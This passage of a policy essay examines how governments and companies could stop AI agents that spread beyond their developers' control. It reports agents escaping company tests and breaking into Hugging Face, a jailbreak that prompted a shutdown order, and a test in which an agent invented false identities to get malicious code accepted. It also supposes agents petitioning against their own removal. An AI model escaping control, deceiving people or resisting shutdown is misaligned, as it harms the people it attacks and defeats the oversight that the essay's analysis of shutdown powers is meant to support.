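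The bill has a much larger gap for copies outside the company's control. If a thief ran a stolen model on rented computers, an order to the developer would shut down the legitimate service and leave the stolen copy running. Neither the thief nor the owner of a hijacked computer would be likely to meet the definition of a covered company. The bill gives CISA no power to order a data centre to disconnect a machine.

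An order also could not recall model weights that a developer has published. A developer that lets anyone download its weights but doesn't run a service itself may not be covered. CISA would have to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, but a broader definition would not delete copies already downloaded. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, objects that a kill switch assumes a central point of control that AI doesn't have. He is right about published or stolen weights, but Fable 5 did have a central point of control.

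CISA could investigate abroad where the law allowed it, but it would have no practical way to make a foreign host obey.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers in the weeks before the newly elected members take their seats. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

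### Powers in the European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power suits a dispute over a risky product better than an emergency, because the Commission will usually want to evaluate the model and talk to the company first. Withdrawing a model from the EU market also would not stop copies running elsewhere.

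The Act may not cover agents that escape from a company's own tests, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exclusion leaves the Commission without authority over such escapes. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once the agents were loose on the internet. But the Act describes real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an escape. Still, it would be odd if an exemption meant to protect research also protected a break-in at another company. The question may soon be answered, as Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic,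 which have both disclosed such escapes, as early as that month.

In Britain, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general law for emergencies such as floods and epidemics. It lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage, including damage to communications, and existing law may not be enough. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and last at most 30 days. Ministers could act quickly under this law, but only if an emergency had begun or was about to. A few dozen agents that had done little harm would probably not qualify as an emergency, even though they would be easiest to remove at that stage.

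### Deciding whom to blame

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, tested how US officials might respond to spreading AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computers around the world.

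What the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, including China if possible |
| AI agents that nobody controlled | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

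The government could not easily prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted to set up a private channel for discussing AI agents with China before any crisis. They rated the government's ability to shut down particular systems as poor, because it would have to work through the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad.

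Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Many participants thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but in RAND's scenario the agents had already spread worldwide, which weakens that conclusion. The finding about blame is more convincing because it came up in all four exercises, while participants were still as uncertain as real officials would be.

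The attack on Hugging Face caused a milder version of the same confusion. Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was. It could still defend its servers, but it could not have asked the right company to stop the agents.

### Where an order would be quick and where it would be unclear

How quickly someone could stop AI agents that were spreading would depend mostly on where the agents were running. The times below are rough estimates based on the botnet takedowns and the two shutdowns of 2026.

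| Where the agents run | Who could order a stop | Likely time | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own computers | The developer, or a government through the developer | Minutes to hours | Whether staff recognise the problem |
| Rented cloud servers | The cloud company, under its contract with the customer | Hours, once it knows which account | Whether anyone notices |
| Hijacked computers in one country | A judge, at the request of police or an injured company | Days to months | Whether investigators can find and stop every copy |
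| A computer whose owner wants to run them | A judge, if the owner is breaking a law | Unclear | Which law applies |
| Computers abroad | The authorities in that country | Days, or never | Whether they see a threat |

The hardest case within a single country may be a computer whose owner runs the agents on purpose. The botnet rule would not help, because nobody has damaged the computer without permission. Owning a copy of a published model is generally legal, so a prosecutor would need evidence that the agents were committing crimes elsewhere. American law has no obvious software equivalent of the New Zealand inspectors' power to order infested goods destroyed.

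Even officials with clear powers might hesitate over when to use them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher suggests agreeing on some automatic thresholds in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. He would use these for accidents. If an AI system deliberately resisted, he would leave the response to officials, who could take stronger measures step by step. Automatic rules make most sense for small, reversible steps, such as pausing a company's tests. The most extreme measure on his scale, shutting down national power grids, should not be automatic because it could kill people.

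How quickly spreading software can be stopped across borders depends on whether the other governments agree. They agreed in the case of Emotet, since no government wanted to defend a tool for bank fraud and extortion. Even then, the FBI could only notify the authorities in over 50 other countries that criminals were using servers on their territory. A government might act more slowly on a notice about AI agents if it suspected that they were an American weapon, or if one of its companies was making money from them. The country that wanted the agents stopped would then have to keep negotiating or, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, violate the other country's sovereignty.

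## Who might object to shutting AI agents down

A clear legal power to stop AI agents would not prevent objections, just as Florida's felling law did not stop homeowners from suing. Nobody has had to remove spreading agents yet, so any account of the objections is partly guesswork. The evidence is better on how people react when a company withdraws an AI model they like. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it within days.

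### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users liked its warm, chatty manner. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and began removing its older models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison noted that there was no notice period (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025, which quotes the release notes). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life".

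The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, admitted that failing to keep the model available had been "a miss" and said the strength of people's attachment had surprised him, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

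OpenAI did not reverse the second withdrawal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users had been promised "plenty of notice", and fifteen days was short for that. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that its newer models had more of the warmth people had missed. Campaigners replied that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that paying users had to keep switching back to it by hand. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 percent may have been several hundred thousand people.

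OpenAI had another reason to retire GPT-4o. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that name the model. The retirement notice doesn't mention these lawsuits.

A petition to keep GPT-4o had almost 21,000 signatures when the model was withdrawn, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026), and 23,930 by October. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One campaign page, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, describes a survey of 645 people that was prepared for state attorneys general. OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The first protest probably succeeded because many paying customers lost the model overnight, whereas most of them had moved on by February.

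### How attached the protesters were

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some posts doing both.

Lai also found that 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice talked about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The share was 52 percent among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", although there were only 31 of those. These posts were not clearly more likely to express grief. People may therefore have protested partly because of how OpenAI withdrew the model, and a few weeks' warning might have calmed some of them.

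Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that contained a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the posts and the checks on its accuracy are unfinished.

Both studies describe committed protesters rather than ordinary users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each. Attachment may also vary between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a small comparison of 150 Japanese and English posts, found more attachment in the Japanese ones.

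People can grow fond of AI models through familiarity, as some did with Colombia's hippos, but the models can also talk to them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. A company could cause this opposition by accident if it trained a model to please people, even if the model had no plan to survive.

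Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to replace the model themselves. They could not copy it because OpenAI had never released its weights. If people became as attached to an agent whose weights anyone can download, some of them would probably keep it running whatever the authorities said.

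### Businesses that depend on a model

People who use a model for work may object for practical reasons. In one post in Lai's collection, someone who runs a creative business called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow". Software companies are more vulnerable to a shutdown because they build models into their own products. A replacement may format its answers differently or refuse different requests, so the companies need time to test it.

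Some businesses may rely on a model without knowing it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that one of their plug-ins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. It reports that in January 2027 OpenAI will withdraw both models from its API, which lets other companies' software use them.

The notice that customers get varies widely. In the table, the date for developers comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the date for ChatGPT's older voice feature comes from a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). The petition opposes removing the feature, partly because some disabled people rely on it.

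| What customers lost | When | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| One version of GPT-4o for developers | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | A few hours at most |
| ChatGPT's Standard Voice | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 31 days |

Even three months' notice is too short for some developers. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about OpenAI's 2026 shutdowns, one developer asks for a year's notice before the company withdraws an embeddings model. These models turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can search, and a business that changes models has to convert its whole archive again. OpenAI already lets companies and universities keep some older models for a while, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and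 Edu Users*.

A government that needs to stop an attack can't offer 91 days. Companies such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would have a real grievance even if the order was justified. They can reduce the damage by keeping a backup model ready. Officials can reduce it further by cutting off only the accounts that run the harmful agents.

Some customers object even to slower progress. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes a proposed class action in which four subscribers accuse four AI companies of agreeing with each other to improve their models more slowly. The competition-law case hasn't been decided, but rival companies that agreed to shut down AI agents might face a similar claim. A government order would probably protect them better than a private agreement.

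### Developers

A developer ordered to withdraw a model loses income and perhaps customers, and may also think the order is wrong. Anthropic complained about the order against its models in June 2026 but obeyed it. R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, made a broader case against the order.

It argued that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. The controls were also easy to get around, since an American could ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. R Street worried most about the precedent. Once the government has cut off a model without published criteria, any later administration can do the same to a company it dislikes, and other countries have a reason to avoid American AI.

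The comparison with GPT-5.5 weakens the government's case, but it could equally be a reason to restrict both models. The worry about abuse is harder to answer because the administration is already in a dispute with Anthropic, though a law like the AI Kill Switch Act would address much of that worry. R Street's complaints are about a disputed weakness in a product, and they would be less persuasive if the model's agents were visibly breaking into other people's systems.

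### Owners of the machines

If agents spread to other people's computers, the owners might object to officials searching those computers or switching them off. Past botnet removals provide little evidence of how often owners would object, partly because the FBI kept its removal of PlugX secret, so many owners had no chance to complain.

Computer owners could reasonably fear that removing the agents would do more damage than leaving them in place. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. A hospital might rather keep using an infected computer that works than risk having it fail during an operation. The FBI was able to test PlugX's delete command beforehand because it was built into the software and always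 did the same thing. Agents that had installed themselves differently on each machine would be harder to remove safely.

Other owners might not want the agents removed. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, imagines an agent that moves to a cloud company's computers. It could keep running there because it pays its own bills, or because the customer paying for it hasn't noticed. A cloud company has little financial reason to investigate a customer who pays on time. Even one owner willing to host AI agents could give them a refuge, as the wedding estate in Lombardy did for squirrels.

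### People who doubt the threat

News reports often say that an AI agent has "gone rogue", meaning that it acted beyond the task it was given (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says the phrase unhelpfully treats software as if it were a person. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blames negligence for the attack on Hugging Face.

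They are probably right about the cause, given the warnings that OpenAI missed. But the cause matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether to stop the agents. Officials set out to eradicate the pike in Lake Davis even though nobody thought the fish intended any harm. If negligence is the main problem, though, governments may prevent more harm by requiring secure test environments than by preparing to shut models down.

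Others doubt that agents could spread far. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks a swarm of agents is unlikely to take over the internet any time soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September 2026 that this might be possible within six to twelve months. Thickstun says the most capable models need huge data centres, so few places in the world could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems.

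Thickstun's argument is strong for the largest models. It is weaker for smaller ones, which need less hardware and keep getting more capable for their size. It also isn't a reason to avoid acting early. If only a few sites can host the agents, investigators have fewer places to check and removal is more likely to work. Someone who finds a takeover far-fetched could still support stopping agents in one data centre.

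As with the apple moth, officials could answer doubters by having independent experts check the evidence. With AI agents, they could start a short pause before the check, since they can end the pause if the experts disagree.

### People who think AI systems may have interests

Some people might object for the sake of the AI system itself. In 2024, a group of researchers including the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have goals of their own in a way that matters morally. They did not claim that any existing system is conscious or has such goals. They wanted companies to start assessing the possibility and to decide in advance how to treat such systems.

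For a shutdown, the argument depends on the probability of harm and the number of copies. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a running agent can be harmed by stopping it, and 10,000 copies are running. If each copy counts separately, the expected number of individuals harmed is 100. But with enough copies, the same arithmetic could make almost any tiny probability decisive, and it isn't clear that identical copies should count separately. The calculation also has to include the people the agents are attacking, whose interests nobody doubts.

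Pope Leo XIV opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. If an agent could be held liable for a break-in, its developer could blame the agent. That is a good reason to keep developers liable, but whether an AI system could suffer is a separate question.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to both AI and animals, so neither an AI agent nor a Colombian hippo could sue in its own name there. Unlike a hippo, an AI system can answer a lawyer who asks what it wants, but its training shapes the answer, so the answer is weak evidence that it wants anything.

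Public opinion is more sympathetic than these laws suggest. In a 2023 survey of American adults, which Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues published in 2025, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. About 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. The survey predates GPT-4o, and opinions may have changed a good deal since. People who support rights for a hypothetical sentient machine also would not necessarily defend an agent that is attacking a hospital.

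The GPT-4o protests add little to this. Wu found that 12 percent of the posts that made a demand concerned rights and welfare, but that category includes the rights of human users. Lai quotes people who begged OpenAI not to "kill" the model, and some may have meant the word literally and others figuratively.

### Stopping a model without deleting it

Unlike a trapper who kills a squirrel, a company that shuts down an AI model can reverse the decision if it keeps the weights, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o within a week. For someone who thinks AI systems may have interests, a shutdown is then more like a long anaesthetic than a death, and the objection to it is much weaker as long as somebody keeps the weights.

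QbitAI reports that Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public or used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express. When Claude Opus 3 retired in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users. The model had said in its interview that it would like to keep writing, and a few weeks later the company gave it a blog.

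The promise might not cover an experimental model that only a few researchers use, such as the one behind most of OpenAI's escaped agents. It could also lapse if Anthropic went bankrupt. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead make preservation a legal duty after a shutdown order.

Weights are also only part of a working agent. Its notes, past conversations and unfinished tasks are stored separately, and investigators would have to save those too to restore the agent as it was. Those files are also evidence of what the agent did, which gives investigators a reason to keep them. If thousands of hijacked computers held identical weights, investigators could keep one secure copy and delete the rest, though this would not satisfy someone who thinks each running copy matters separately.

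Preserving a model does not help the people who used it. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, pointed out in August 2025 that people who already relied on GPT-4o for advice could be hurt if it vanished without warning. Fiesler also saw a case for changing the model, because OpenAI had admitted that it sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

By 2026 GPT-4o's supporters were asking for less than they had at first. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October. A promise not to delete the weights would require little of OpenAI. Publishing them would let users keep the model permanently, but nobody could then withdraw it. That may be acceptable for an old chatbot, but it would be reckless for a model whose agents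 had already broken into other companies.

### When the agent is attacking someone

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who lost a product they valued, and there is little evidence about stopping an agent that is attacking others. Outsiders had little reason to object when OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026. The clearest complaints about botnet takedowns came from bystanders such as No-IP's customers.

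The two kinds of objection could combine if the attacking agents ran on a popular model. Stopping the model would take a product away from millions of people, most of whom would see no sign of an attack. Users got OpenAI to reverse its decision within a day in August 2025, while Florida's homeowners took about eight months to get their first injunction against the 1,900-foot rule. OpenAI had little to lose by giving in, and a company facing a real attack would have much stronger reasons to refuse. But its best customers would be pressing it to restore the model while it still knew little about what its agents were doing.

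Officials might also struggle to tell who was objecting. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent created several false identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, according to the institute's report, quoted by Techdirt. Such an agent could presumably also sign petitions and post comments against its own removal.
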